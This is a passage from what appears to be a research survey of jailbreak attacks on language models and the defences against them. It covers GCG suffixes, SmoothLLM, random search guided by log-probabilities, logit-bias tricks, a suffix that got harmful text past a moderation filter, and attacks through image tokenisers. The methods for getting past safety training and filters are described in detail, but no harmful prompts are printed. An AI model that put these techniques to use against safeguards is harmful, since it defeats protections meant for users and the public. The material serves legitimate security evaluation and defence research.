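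A failed transfer is much harder to interpret than a successful one. In 2023, transferred prompts succeeded on Claude 2 only 2.1% of the time, by far the lowest rate among the five closed models. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) then reported 100% on Claude 2.0, also by transfer. That attack combined a hand-written prompt with a suffix found on GPT-4 by random search, using the model's output probabilities. The two studies used different requests and judges, and the hand-written part may account for most of the later attack's success. Even so, the 2.1% rate was a very poor measure of Claude 2's safety.

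The same attack succeeded on 98% of requests to Claude 3 Haiku, 100% to Claude 3 Sonnet and 96% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but failed on every request to Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus. Those failures may reflect better training, or this particular prompt may just not have suited those models, and the experiment can't show which.

Sometimes a filter blocks a prompt before it reaches the model. Zou and colleagues noticed that Claude's chat website seemed to block many of their requests this way, whereas the API did not. They had shown their results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication, and expected their examples to stop working. Meade and colleagues said little about closed models because they could not know what the owners had patched or which filters they were running. According to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), companies that host their own models usually add such filters.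 A filter that stops an attack protects the public, but an evaluator learns nothing about the model itself from the result.

The search may also have been too narrow. GCG places its tokens at the end of the prompt, but *SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tried every position in 50 harmful prompts to Llama-2, and the end was never the best one. Other black-box attacks may also achieve some goals that transfer cannot. Transferred prompts alone could not make GPT-3.5 output exact harmful strings, but *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* did so by querying the model during the search.

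An evaluator with the weights could resolve much of this uncertainty by attacking the model directly and comparing the results with those of the transfer attack. If the direct attack does far better, the model has weaknesses that secrecy is helping to hide. If the transfer attack does better, the direct attack is faulty or the gradient is masked. Outsiders can't make this comparison for a closed model, so they depend on its owner to make it or let someone else do so.

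Repeated failures of transfer still have some value for the owner, because they suggest that an attacker can't prepare a prompt elsewhere and expect it to work first time. The attacker has to learn from queries to the target, which the owner can limit. This makes an attack harder but not impossible. In the summer of 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* tested seven flagship models through their owners' APIs, without access to any weights, and still found universal jailbreaks in some of them.

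## 2023 to 2026: Rewriting, random changes and rounding as barriers to gradient attacks on generative models

Within months of the publication of Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), researchers were testing defences that alter a prompt before the model reads it. An attacker can't differentiate through a program that rewrites text or scrambles letters at random, so these defences mask the gradient much as the clean-up steps for images did. Unlike masking alone, they may also stop a finished adversarial prompt from working. An evaluator can separate the two effects by building an adversarial prompt on the undefended model and then sending it through the defence. If the prompt still works, the defence has only hidden the gradient. If it fails, the defence has removed that prompt's effect, though a prompt designed for the defence might still succeed.

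### Paraphrasing

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Neel Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before an open chatbot answered it. A GCG suffix is gibberish that relies on an exact sequence of tokens, and a paraphraser usually leaves it out. They optimized the suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco together and also tested them on a third chatbot, Alpaca. The table gives attack success rates.

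| Model | Request alone | With suffix | With suffix, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. Alpaca complies with nearly any harmful request, so the suffix had little effect on it to begin with. Its compliance rate fell slightly because ChatGPT sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request.

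The models also became less useful. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies to ordinary instructions with those of a reference model, performance fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. ChatGPT occasionally answered an instruction instead of rephrasing it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information.

An attacker who knows about the paraphraser can attack it too. The attacker first optimizes a prompt that works on the chatbot, then a longer one that makes the paraphraser output the first prompt word for word. Jain and colleagues did this with GCG against an open paraphraser of 7 billion parameters, which reproduced all ten tokens of the suffix. This single demonstration required the paraphraser's weights. The researchers expected the attack to be harder without the weights, so the defence depends partly on keeping them secret from an informed attacker.

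### Breaking up tokens

A tokeniser builds tokens by merging characters into longer and longer pieces. Jain and colleagues tried skipping 40% of these merges at random, so that "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". The text stays the same, but the model no longer receives the tokens that the attacker optimised.

This disrupted finished prompts less than paraphrasing did. The attack success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but rose from 70% to 78% on Falcon. On AlpacaEval, Vicuna's win rate dropped from 54.4% to 47.6% and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%. Vicuna also complied with 11% of harmful requests that had no suffix, up from 6%. The researchers suspected that it had learned in training to refuse only requests with the usual tokens.

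They also tested a suffix made of single characters with spaces between them, which leaves the defence little to break up. It did no better than the original suffix, with success rates of 11% on Vicuna and 50% on Guanaco, but they had optimized it without the random splitting. A stronger attack could optimize the suffix over many random splits using Expectation over Transformation, the averaging method that defeated random resizing of images. The result is little evidence of how the defence would fare against such an attack.

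### SmoothLLM's vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, combined random changes with a vote:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and change q% of the characters in each, by replacing scattered characters, replacing one continuous patch or inserting new ones.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Have an automatic judge label each reply as a jailbreak or not.
4. If more than half of the replies are jailbreaks, return one of them. Otherwise, return one of the other replies.

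The random changes and the vote both block the gradient, and the changes also damage any suffix in the prompt. If each copy independently has a probability α of not being jailbroken, the defence succeeds with probability

Σₜ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

where t runs from N/2, rounded up, to N, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

Suppose there are five copies and a suffix survives the changes 20% of the time, so α is 0.8. Exactly three, four or five copies are safe with probabilities 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, which total about 0.942. The attack therefore succeeds 5.8% of the time instead of 20%. But the vote amplifies whichever result is more common. A prompt that survives in 60% of copies gets through 68% of the time, and one that survives in 80% gets through 94% of the time.

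On the requests from the original GCG paper, GCG suffixes succeeded 98% of the time on an undefended Vicuna and about half the time on Llama-2. When the defence used scattered character replacements and more than six copies, both rates fell below 1%. On a newer set of requests, the researchers used ten copies, changed 5% of the characters, and compared GCG with PAIR, an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewords the request in ordinary prose.

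| Attack | Defence | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 58% | 2% | 34% | 1% |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| PAIR | None | 82% | 4% | 76% | 50% |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 47% | 1% | 12% | 25% |

PAIR's prompts survive better because a sentence with a few wrong letters keeps its meaning.

The defence also makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two choices per question, Llama-2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies and 5% patches, and to 64.3% with scattered replacements. Guessing scores 50%, so the scattered replacements removed almost half of the model's advantage over chance. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) therefore proposed replacing the random character changes with paraphrases, summaries and other rewrites that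 keep the prompt's meaning.

SmoothLLM's mathematical guarantee depends on α, which Robey and his co-authors calculated by assuming that a suffix always fails once at least k of its characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption and found that the success rate declines gradually. Their curve for patches on Llama-2 gives a 9.7% success rate after ten changed characters and levels off at about 4.3%. They proposed a weaker assumption, that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes. However, they estimated ε by averaging over many suffixes, while the voting formula requires the rate for a single prompt. If one suffix in twenty survived nearly every change, the average would be only 5%, but the vote would almost never stop that suffix.

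### Attacks designed for SmoothLLM

Robey and colleagues proved that SmoothLLM is not differentiable and concluded that GCG cannot attack it adaptively. Work on images had already shown that this doesn't follow, since an attacker can use the gradient of a smooth stand-in. Robey and colleagues also tried a stand-in, which changed tokens at random. SmoothLLM itself changes characters, which alters how many tokens each copy of the prompt contains, so the gradients for different copies have different sizes and can't be averaged. They ran GCG on the stand-in's average loss over the copies, and the resulting prompts were no more successful against SmoothLLM than ordinary GCG prompts.

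This could mean that SmoothLLM is robust or that the attack was weak. It helps to check how often the prompts beat the stand-in itself. If they rarely do, GCG has failed to solve the harder problem, and if they often do, changing tokens is a poor imitation of changing characters.

*JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark, tested SmoothLLM with prompts that attackers had prepared on undefended models. One attack combined a hand-written prompt with a suffix found by random search. SmoothLLM cut its success rate from 90% to 0% on Llama-2, but only from 89% to 68% on Vicuna. *JailbreakBench* warns that such transferred prompts give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

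An adaptive attack soon did much better on Llama-2. In *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) filled the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. Their program swaps one example at a time and keeps the swap if it lowers the loss, which requires the model's output scores but no gradient. To attack SmoothLLM, they searched for a set of examples that also worked on randomly altered copies of the prompt. With eight examples, the attack succeeded on at least 80% of 50 requests to the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2, for all three kinds of change and for values of q up to 20%.

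The adapted search may not fully explain the attack's success, because the attack also used a formatting trick and whole sentences survive misspellings better than a GCG suffix does. But the result shows that a defence can stop nearly all finished suffixes and still leave the model open to a prompt designed for it. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) nevertheless repeats the older reasoning that only black-box methods can attack a non-differentiable defence adaptively, and uses PAIR for its own adaptive test.

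Some prompts get past these defences without any adaptation. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, collected 100 jailbreaks in fluent language, mostly from public sources, and tried them on six open models. The average success rate was 13.33% with no defence, 15.17% with SmoothLLM and 16.00% with a vote over rewrites that kept the meaning, though the last test used twice as many prompts. Results varied widely between models, and four of them refused every prompt when undefended. On Microsoft's Phi-4, SmoothLLM raised the rate from 24% to 38%. That was the largest increase among 30 comparisons, so it may be partly chance, but the results show no sign that SmoothLLM helps against fluent prompts.

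Errors by the judges make some measured success rates too high. When SmoothLLM changes too many characters, the model may reply that the question makes no sense, and a judge that looks for refusal phrases counts this as a jailbreak. *Self-Instruct Few-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that a language model used as a judge sometimes labelled gibberish replies as unsafe.

### Is a costly attack a safe one?

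Jain and colleagues argued that increasing the computation an attack needs might protect language models better than it had protected image classifiers. An attack on an image can succeed after a single gradient computation, but the GCG attack in their tests used 513,000 model evaluations, a difference they put at five to six orders of magnitude. They proposed limiting attackers in experiments by how much computation they may use, instead of by how far they may change the input, and argued that a defence is valuable if it greatly increases the computation an attack needs.

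Their best evidence came from a filter that blocks improbable text. They added a term to GCG's loss to make it also favour probable suffixes. When they gave this term too much weight, the jailbreak stopped working. At the highest useful weight, the attacks almost always passed a filter that scores the whole prompt at once, but only 20% passed a version that checks it ten tokens at a time. They wrote that they would have expected an attack on images to achieve both aims quickly. But cutting the suffix from 20 tokens to ten raised the attack's average success rate from 32% to 52% and also helped it pass the filter.

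The main reply is that slowing an attack doesn't make the model more robust, as Athalye and colleagues had already argued about images. The measured effort of an attack also depends on the algorithm, and someone may invent a more efficient one. In *JailbreakBench*, GCG used 256,000 queries per request and succeeded on 3% of requests to Llama-2. The attack with a hand-written prompt and random search averaged 25 queries and succeeded on 90%. That count excludes the work of preparing the prompt and the starting suffix, but an attacker can prepare them once and reuse them.

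Voting adds little work compared with this 10,000-fold difference. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) used SmoothLLM with six copies, so testing each candidate prompt took six replies from the model instead of one. The defender must also generate six replies to every harmless request, while the attacker needs the extra replies only during the search.

Jain and colleagues cited the image-cleaning defence of Nie and colleagues as an example of protection through the computation an attack requires. They said nobody had broken it, perhaps only because attacking it took too much computation. Later papers list much lower accuracy for that defence under a gradient attack than under a cruder approximation, though in somewhat different settings. Jain and colleagues were cautious about their own argument, writing that the weakness of text optimizers "may rapidly change in the future. Or it may not."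 The need for heavy computation can deter an attacker with few computing resources, but a defender can't assume that attacks will always need as much computation as the most efficient one known today.

### Images that become tokens

Many chatbots that accept pictures pass the image data to the language model as continuous numbers, so an attacker can follow the gradient back to the pixels. Chameleon, an open model from Meta, converts both text and pictures into tokens. Its image tokeniser computes 1,024 lists of numbers from a picture and replaces each with a token from a fixed vocabulary. A small change to a pixel usually leaves every token the same, so the gradient is zero. Meta designed it this way so that one model could handle text and images together, and the gradient masking is a side effect.

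In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to imitate the tokeniser's last step so that they could get a gradient. The idea is the same as in Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, except that they used the stand-in for both passes instead of keeping the real defence on the forward pass. One version of the network outputs the internal numbers Chameleon uses to represent a token. The other, called one-hot, outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary. They optimized one image for each of 80 harmful requests, without limiting how strange it could look, and then put the real tokeniser back.

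| Attack on Chameleon-7B | With the stand-in | With the real tokeniser |
|---|---|---|
| Image, internal-numbers version | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Image, one-hot version | 71.3% | 47.5% |

Without any attack, 2.5% of the requests succeeded. Nearly half of the one-hot images still worked on the unmodified model, so the tokeniser had hidden weaknesses without removing them. The other kind of image worked only on a modified version of Chameleon that nobody uses.

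With the real tokeniser, the best image attack succeeds less often than GCG, the text attack, which succeeded on 63.8% of the requests. The paper concludes that image attacks work better than text attacks because it compares GCG with the image attacks that used the stand-in, which succeeded more often and needed less than half as much computation.

The one-hot version also masked gradients. It learned its task so well that it gave one token a probability of almost 1 and the rest almost 0, which made the gradient vanish, as in defensive distillation. At a softmax temperature of 1, the attack succeeded on 12.9% of requests with the stand-in and none with the real tokeniser. A temperature of 6 gave the results in the table, but at 10 the attack again failed on every request with the real tokeniser. An evaluator who tried only temperatures of 1 and 10 could have concluded that Chameleon was robust.

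Images optimized on Chameleon-7B did not transfer. They succeeded on none of the requests on the 30-billion-parameter version, and on 10.0% on LLaVA-1.6, which has a different design, compared with 8.8% without an attack. GCG suffixes succeeded on 6.3% and 41.3% on the same two models. Rando and colleagues note that jailbreak images also transfer poorly between models without an image tokeniser, so the tokeniser is probably not the cause. These results suggest that secret weights protect a closed model against jailbreak images more than the tokeniser does.

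### Rounding inside the model

People who run language models on their own computers often use quantised versions, which store numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, describe the conversion as

X_q = clip(⌊X/S⌋ + Z)

Here X is the original number, S is the step size and Z is an offset. The half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number, and clip keeps the result within the available range. As with the rounding filter, the derivative is zero almost everywhere, so quantisation can mask gradients even though developers use it only to save resources.

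Rounding flattens the gradient if the software rounds activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes from the prompt, but not if it rounds only the weights. The weights stay constant while the model runs, so the output can still change smoothly with the prompt's embeddings, and an attacker can still compute the gradient.

Huang and colleagues write that attackers easily get round the masking by building prompts on a full-precision copy and transferring them to the quantised model. They also write that such attacks are often more successful on quantised models than on full-precision ones. They cite earlier work for the method but give no success rates alongside either claim. Transfer is plausible because developers try to keep a quantised model's outputs close to the original's, so the original is an unusually good substitute. An attacker with the quantised weights could also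 ignore the rounding on the backward pass, as attacks on image defences do. The claim that quantised models are easier to attack needs more support, such as a test of the same prompts on a full-precision model and on versions quantised to several levels of precision.

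## 2024 to 2026: Search guided by scores and replies, and what services stopped revealing

A company that hosts its own language model keeps the gradient secret by keeping the weights secret. In early 2024, several companies still showed customers the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, and some let customers adjust those probabilities. Attackers used this information in place of the gradient. OpenAI and Google soon restricted it, though in response to an attack that copied part of their models, not to jailbreaks.

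### Why a score can replace a gradient

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the gradient only to shortlist changes to a prompt, and needs only scores to choose among them. An attacker with score access can therefore generate candidate changes at random and use the scores to choose among them.

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Maksym Andriushchenko and two colleagues do this with a random search:

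1. Add a suffix of 25 tokens to the request.
2. Replace a few neighbouring tokens at a random position in the suffix.
3. Send the new prompt to the model and read the log-probability (the logarithm of the probability) that the reply begins with a chosen word of agreement.
4. Keep the change if this figure has risen, undo it if not, and go back to step 2.

Suppose the chosen word has a probability of 0.1%, a loss of 6.9. If a change lowers the probability to 0.05%, the loss rises to 7.6 and the attacker undoes the change. If the next change raises it to 0.3%, the loss falls to 5.8 and the attacker keeps the change. Without a gradient to suggest which tokens to try, the attacker can find useful changes only by testing them. The search allows up to 10,000 iterations and ten restarts, though one start was usually enough.

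The researchers tested the attack on 50 harmful requests. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. The researchers warn that even a reply rated 10 may not really help an attacker.

*PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the gradient helps in attacks on the chat version of Llama-2-7B. With the gradient, the paper's improved version of GCG made the model begin its reply with the exact target words on 94% of requests after 1,000 rounds. When candidates were picked at random instead, the rate fell only to 78%. This still beat the original GCG's 56%, but mostly because the original code tried to make Llama-2 begin its reply without the blank space it almost always puts first. Correcting this alone raised GCG's rate to 76%.

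Scores from a hosted model can also be noisy. Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same prompt 1,000 times with settings that should make its output repeatable, but the log-probabilities still varied. This noise can make a random search keep a useless change or discard a good one. It resembles a weak version of the random defences for images, though it did little to protect the model. In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Jonathan Hayase and colleagues found that the loss of one prompt on a GPT-3.5 model varied with a standard deviation of 0.068, while the best and worst prompts they were considering usually differed by at least 3, so they did not average out the noise.

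### What the search added to hand-written prompts

Andriushchenko and colleagues put each request into a long prompt, written by hand and refined on GPT-3.5 Turbo, that set rules for the reply. On harder requests, they started the search from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request. The table shows the attack success rate as they added each part.

| Model | Prompt alone | With random search | With search from an earlier suffix |
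|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | – | – |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |
| GPT-4o, with its own prompt | 72% | – | 100% |

The GPT-3.5 Turbo result cannot be used to judge the search, because the prompt alone had already succeeded on every request. On Llama-3, the prompt alone never succeeded, so the whole rise came from the search. On GPT-4o, the standard prompt never worked and adding random search barely helped, but a prompt written specifically for that model succeeded on 72% of requests before any search. R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, also required a different prompt.

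These comparisons test the search only in combination with a prompt. Sitawarin and colleagues ran a random search without one on Llama-2-7B, and it succeeded on 26% of 50 requests, using up to 25,000 queries per request. Human judges decided which replies were harmful, so the figure is not strictly comparable with those in the table. Still, the prompt alone scored 0% on this model, and both results are well short of the 100% that the prompt and search reached together with a good starting suffix.

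A prompt and a search work well together partly because the search needs a score that it can try to raise. OpenAI's interface listed only the 20 most probable tokens, so an attacker could not see the probability of an agreeing word that ranked lower. A prompt that asks for that word can bring it onto the list, and the search can then make it more probable.

### A substitute's gradient and the target's scores

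Random search can take many queries, and providers charge for queries to hosted models. Sitawarin and colleagues estimated that the 256,000 queries in a full GCG search would cost about $18 per harmful request on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their attack, PAL, needs fewer queries because it runs most of the search on a substitute model, Vicuna-7B.

PAL starts from a suffix built on the substitute. In each round, it uses the substitute's gradient to generate 128 candidates and sends the target only the 32 with the lowest loss on the substitute. It then uses the target's scores to choose which candidate to keep. This corrects the substitute's mistakes in every round, whereas a transfer attack relies on the substitute's final suffix. The attacker can also train the substitute on the target's replies during the attack.

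The table compares PAL with random search and with TAP, an attack in which a language model rewrites prompts after reading the target's replies.

| Attack | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 26% | – | – |
| PAL | 48% | 78% | 70% |
| PAL, with the substitute trained during the attack | 42% | 84% | 74% |
| TAP | 4% | 80% | 58% |

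The substitute nearly doubled the success of random search on Llama-2. On the June version of GPT-3.5, the better form of PAL beat TAP by only two requests out of 50, and the TAP figure comes from an earlier study with slightly different judging. But PAL without the extra training was cheaper on that version, at an average of 24 cents per successful jailbreak, compared with $1.34 for TAP.

The words that PAL tries to elicit are only a rough indicator of success. Only six of the 37 jailbreaks of the November version began with those exact words. In the other 31, the model complied in different words.

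Hayase and colleagues tried the harder task of making a model output an exact harmful string. They used Mistral 7B as a substitute to cut 8,192 candidates to 32, then chose among those using the target's scores. They considered Mistral 7B unsuitable for building prompts that would transfer to other models, because it had no safety training, but it could still rank candidates. In a test on open models, suffixes built on Vicuna-13B never made Vicuna-7B output the exact string. The attack succeeded on 38.8% of strings when it also used Vicuna-7B's scores, and on 79.1% when the substitute was an exact copy of the target.

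The attack made a GPT-3.5 model output 79.6% of 574 target strings for at most ten cents each, and 86.0% for at most 20 cents. A good starting prompt was as important here as it was for the hand-written prompts. The attack's starting prompt, which repeats the target string, produced 28% of the strings without any search. When the researchers started from random tokens instead, the attack produced only two of the first 20 strings.

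Attackers can also use a filter's scores to evade it. OpenAI's moderation service rated text from 0 to 1 in several categories of harm, and Hayase and colleagues used the sum of the ratings as their loss. With 2,000 requests to the service and no substitute model, they found a 20-token suffix that got 99.2% of 554 new harmful strings past the filter. About a third of the strings in the full collection would have passed without a suffix.

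### What OpenAI stopped revealing

An attacker who wants a model to produce a particular reply needs the probability of every token in it. For some models, OpenAI's interface at first let customers include the reply in the prompt and get the log-probabilities of all its tokens. OpenAI removed this option around September 2023. For its chat models, it then offered the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each step, which would rarely include a harmful word.

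Both research groups got round this with logit bias, a setting that lets customers add a constant to a token's logit to make it more or less likely. A large enough bias b pushes any token into the top five. The probability shown there, p_b, is too high, but the attacker can work out the true one, p:

p = p_b / (eᵇ(1 − p_b) + p_b)

Suppose the attacker adds a bias of 10 to a token and the interface then shows a probability of 68.8% for it. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, the true probability is 0.688 ÷ (22,000 × 0.312 + 0.688), or about 0.01%. The original ranking would not have shown a token this rare.

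Scoring a whole reply this way takes many queries, because the attacker has to recover its tokens one at a time. PAL therefore drops a candidate as soon as the model's reply departs from the intended words. Without this shortcut, a budget of 25,000 queries would have allowed only 21 rounds.

In early March 2024, OpenAI changed the logit_bias setting so that it still affected which token the model picked but no longer affected the log-probabilities shown. Customers noticed quickly, and one user dated the change to March 3 in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

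The reason was a different attack, in which Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used the same setting to recover complete lists of logits. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* describes the method. A language model computes its logits by multiplying a shorter list of h internal numbers by a large matrix. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama, for example, h is 4,096 and there are 32,000 logits. However many prompts an attacker tries, at most h of the lists of logits can be linearly independent. The attacker can count the independent lists to find h, and combine them to recover the matrix, up to a change of coordinates. For less than $20, the researchers extracted this matrix from two OpenAI models, ada and babbage. They warned the companies affected, and both OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

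Researchers disagree about how far the change protected OpenAI's models from jailbreaks. Andriushchenko and colleagues write that it made both substitute-guided attacks ineffective. Hayase and colleagues agree that their formula stopped working, but say that, as of May 2024, an attacker could still recover the probabilities at a much higher cost. The attacker raises the bias on a token until the model outputs it, and the bias required shows how much less likely that token was than the most likely token.

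The change also did nothing against a search that reads log-probabilities directly. At about the same time, OpenAI began to show more of them. A user reported in another forum thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, that the interface now returned the 20 most likely tokens instead of five. Andriushchenko and colleagues used that longer list to attack a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and their attack succeeded on every request.

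OpenAI still gives customers the kind of moderation score that guided Hayase and colleagues' search. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, since June 2026 customers can get moderation scores for both the prompt and the reply along with the reply itself. Hayase and colleagues attacked an older moderation classifier, so their success rate may not apply to the current one.

### Attacks that work from the replies alone

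Anthropic revealed no log-probabilities for its Claude models and offered no logit bias, so an attacker could not run the random search on them. But a suffix found with GPT-4's scores worked on several Claude models and failed on others. Scores from one company's model can therefore help an attacker against models from a company that reveals none.

Anthropic's interface also let customers write the beginning of the model's reply. Attackers use the random search to make an agreeing first word more probable, so an attacker who can write that word doesn't need to search. Andriushchenko and colleagues combined this option with the hand-written prompt and succeeded on 100% of requests to every Claude model they tested. Most models took at most ten attempts per request, but Claude 2.1 took up to 100, and GPT-4 wrongly counted some of Claude 2.1's replies as harmful.

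When an interface returns only text, an attacker can create a score from the reply. PAIR, from 2023, uses one language model to write prompts and another to rate how fully the target complied. The first model then revises its prompt based on the target's reply and the rating. TAP extends this by exploring several rewordings at once and dropping the least promising. The ratings are much coarser than log-probabilities, but the attacker model can also use the reply to identify what the target objected to, which log-probabilities don't show.

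Sitawarin and colleagues doubted the strength of such attacks because the attacker model tries only prompts that it would naturally write. They also cited evidence that simple paraphrasing works about as well. Reported success rates vary widely. In results collected by Andriushchenko and colleagues, PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests to Llama-2-7B and TAP on 4%. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 48% and 44% for the same model. Its 160 questions include topics such as political campaigning, on which many models comply without any attack. Llama-2 gave a forbidden answer to 31% of the questions when they were asked plainly, so PAIR added 17 percentage points and TAP added 13.

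Sitawarin and colleagues pointed out that hiding log-probabilities and removing logit bias would make an interface much less useful without stopping PAIR or TAP. These restrictions would also leave attackers other sources of information, such as the training loss that companies may report to customers who fine-tune a model. This loss falls as the customer's chosen replies become more probable, and Labunets and colleagues showed in 2025 that attackers can use it to guide a search for prompt injections.

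### Filtering the prompt

A company can also leave its scores visible and block suspicious prompts before the model sees them. Chu and colleagues tested 17 attacks on nine models with eight defences, including Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta that detects jailbreaks. The table gives each attack's average success rate across the models. The figures for GCG cover only the open models, because GCG needs gradients.

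| Attack | No added defence | Filter for improbable text | Prompt-Guard | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt and random search | 87% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 57% | 9% | 12% | 2% |
| PAIR | 64% | 64% | 56% | 16% |
| TAP | 65% | 65% | 59% | 19% |

With no added defence, the random-search attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues was the most successful of the 17, but Prompt-Guard stopped it completely. Chu and colleagues explain that its prompts all come from the same hand-written text, so a classifier can easily recognize them. PAIR and TAP, which write a new prompt for each request, got past Prompt-Guard most of the time. The filter for improbable text missed all the random-search prompts, probably because their long readable part outweighs the garbled suffix.

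The 0% applies to prompts prepared without the filter in mind. An attacker who knew about Prompt-Guard could reword the fixed text, or include the filter's score in the loss, as Hayase and colleagues did with OpenAI's moderation service. Prompt-Guard therefore protects well against people who copy a published attack, but this test doesn't show how it would do against someone who designs a new one.

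### Scores that mislead the attacker

Another way to hide the gradient is to return scores that point the attacker in the wrong direction. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, proposed such a defence for image classifiers. The defence changes only the probabilities that the classifier returns.

Attackers with score access often use the gap between the two highest probabilities as their loss. When the gap closes, the classifier is about to change its answer. Let f be the true gap for an image x and f̃ the gap that an attacker sees. The defence chooses the returned probabilities p̃ to solve

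minimize ⟨∇f(x), ∇f̃(x)⟩, subject to ‖p − p̃‖₁ ≤ ξ

where p is the true list of probabilities. The inner product is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite ones. The limit ξ, set to 0.5, caps the sum of the absolute changes to the probabilities. The defence also keeps the top label the same, so accuracy does not fall.

The exact problem is circular, because the gradient the attacker sees depends on probabilities the defence has yet to set. Javeri and colleagues therefore assume that the altered logits respond to the image almost as the original ones do. They calculate the most misleading direction from the classifier's true derivatives and search for probabilities that nearly produce it. On ImageNet, they change only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities before rescaling the list. The defence adds about 15% to the classifier's running time.

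Earlier defences mostly added random noise to the scores, which an attacker can average out. This one always returns the same answer to the same image, so averaging repeated queries does not help. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with at most 1,000 queries per image. The last column gives the lowest rate among four rival defences.

| Attack | What it limits | No defence | Gradient Confusion | Best rival |
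|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Euclidean size of the change | 82.7% | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| Square | Euclidean size of the change | 87.8% | 4.2% | 9.8% |
| Sign | Change per pixel value | 99.0% | 14.5% | 21.1% |
| Bandit | Change per pixel value | 98.0% | 28.1% | 25.1% |
| Square | Change per pixel value | 99.4% | 30.7% | 43.4% |
| BruSLe | Number of pixels changed | 79.8% | 38.6% | 51.8% |

These are large reductions, though the better attack methods still succeed on about a third of images. The defence's advantage over rivals was less consistent on ImageNet. When the classifier was a vision transformer, an older defence called AAA, which also adjusts scores to mislead attackers, did better against the Sign attack and both versions of Square.

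The defence also distorts the probabilities more than the limit of 0.5 implies. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the sum of the absolute changes averaged 0.58 and reached 1.25, probably because the program rescales the probabilities after applying the limit. On average, 29% of the total probability moved from some classes to others. Rival defences averaged between 0.11 and 0.33. The distortion may make the service much less useful to customers who rely on the confidence scores, though it doesn't affect those who need only the label.

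How much the attacker can learn from the scores depends on the angle between the true gradient and the visible one. Javeri and colleagues prove that, for very small random steps, the probability that an attacker relying on the scores will misjudge whether a step helped is at least the angle divided by 180°. In a sample of ten ImageNet photographs, many of the angles were near 50°, which corresponds to an error rate of about 28%. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle stayed around 25° to 28°. At 90° the scores would reveal nothing about the direction, and at larger angles they would steer the attacker the wrong way. At the smaller angles measured, a small step along the visible gradient still lowers the true loss, but more slowly. The defence should therefore delay attacks more than it prevents them. Because the attacks were limited to 1,000 queries, it is unclear how many would succeed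 with more.

Javeri and colleagues also tried two adaptive versions of the Square attack on the ImageNet transformer. One uses Expectation over Transformation to average ten replies to each query, and it succeeded on 24.0% of images. The other, Pendulum, reverses direction when progress stalls, and it succeeded on 30.1%. The ordinary Square attack, with a limit on the change per pixel value, had succeeded on 33.8% against the same classifier. If the adaptive versions had the same limit, adapting the attack made it weaker, which suggests it was adapted poorly. Averaging was bound to fail because the ten replies were identical, so the extra nine queries added no information.

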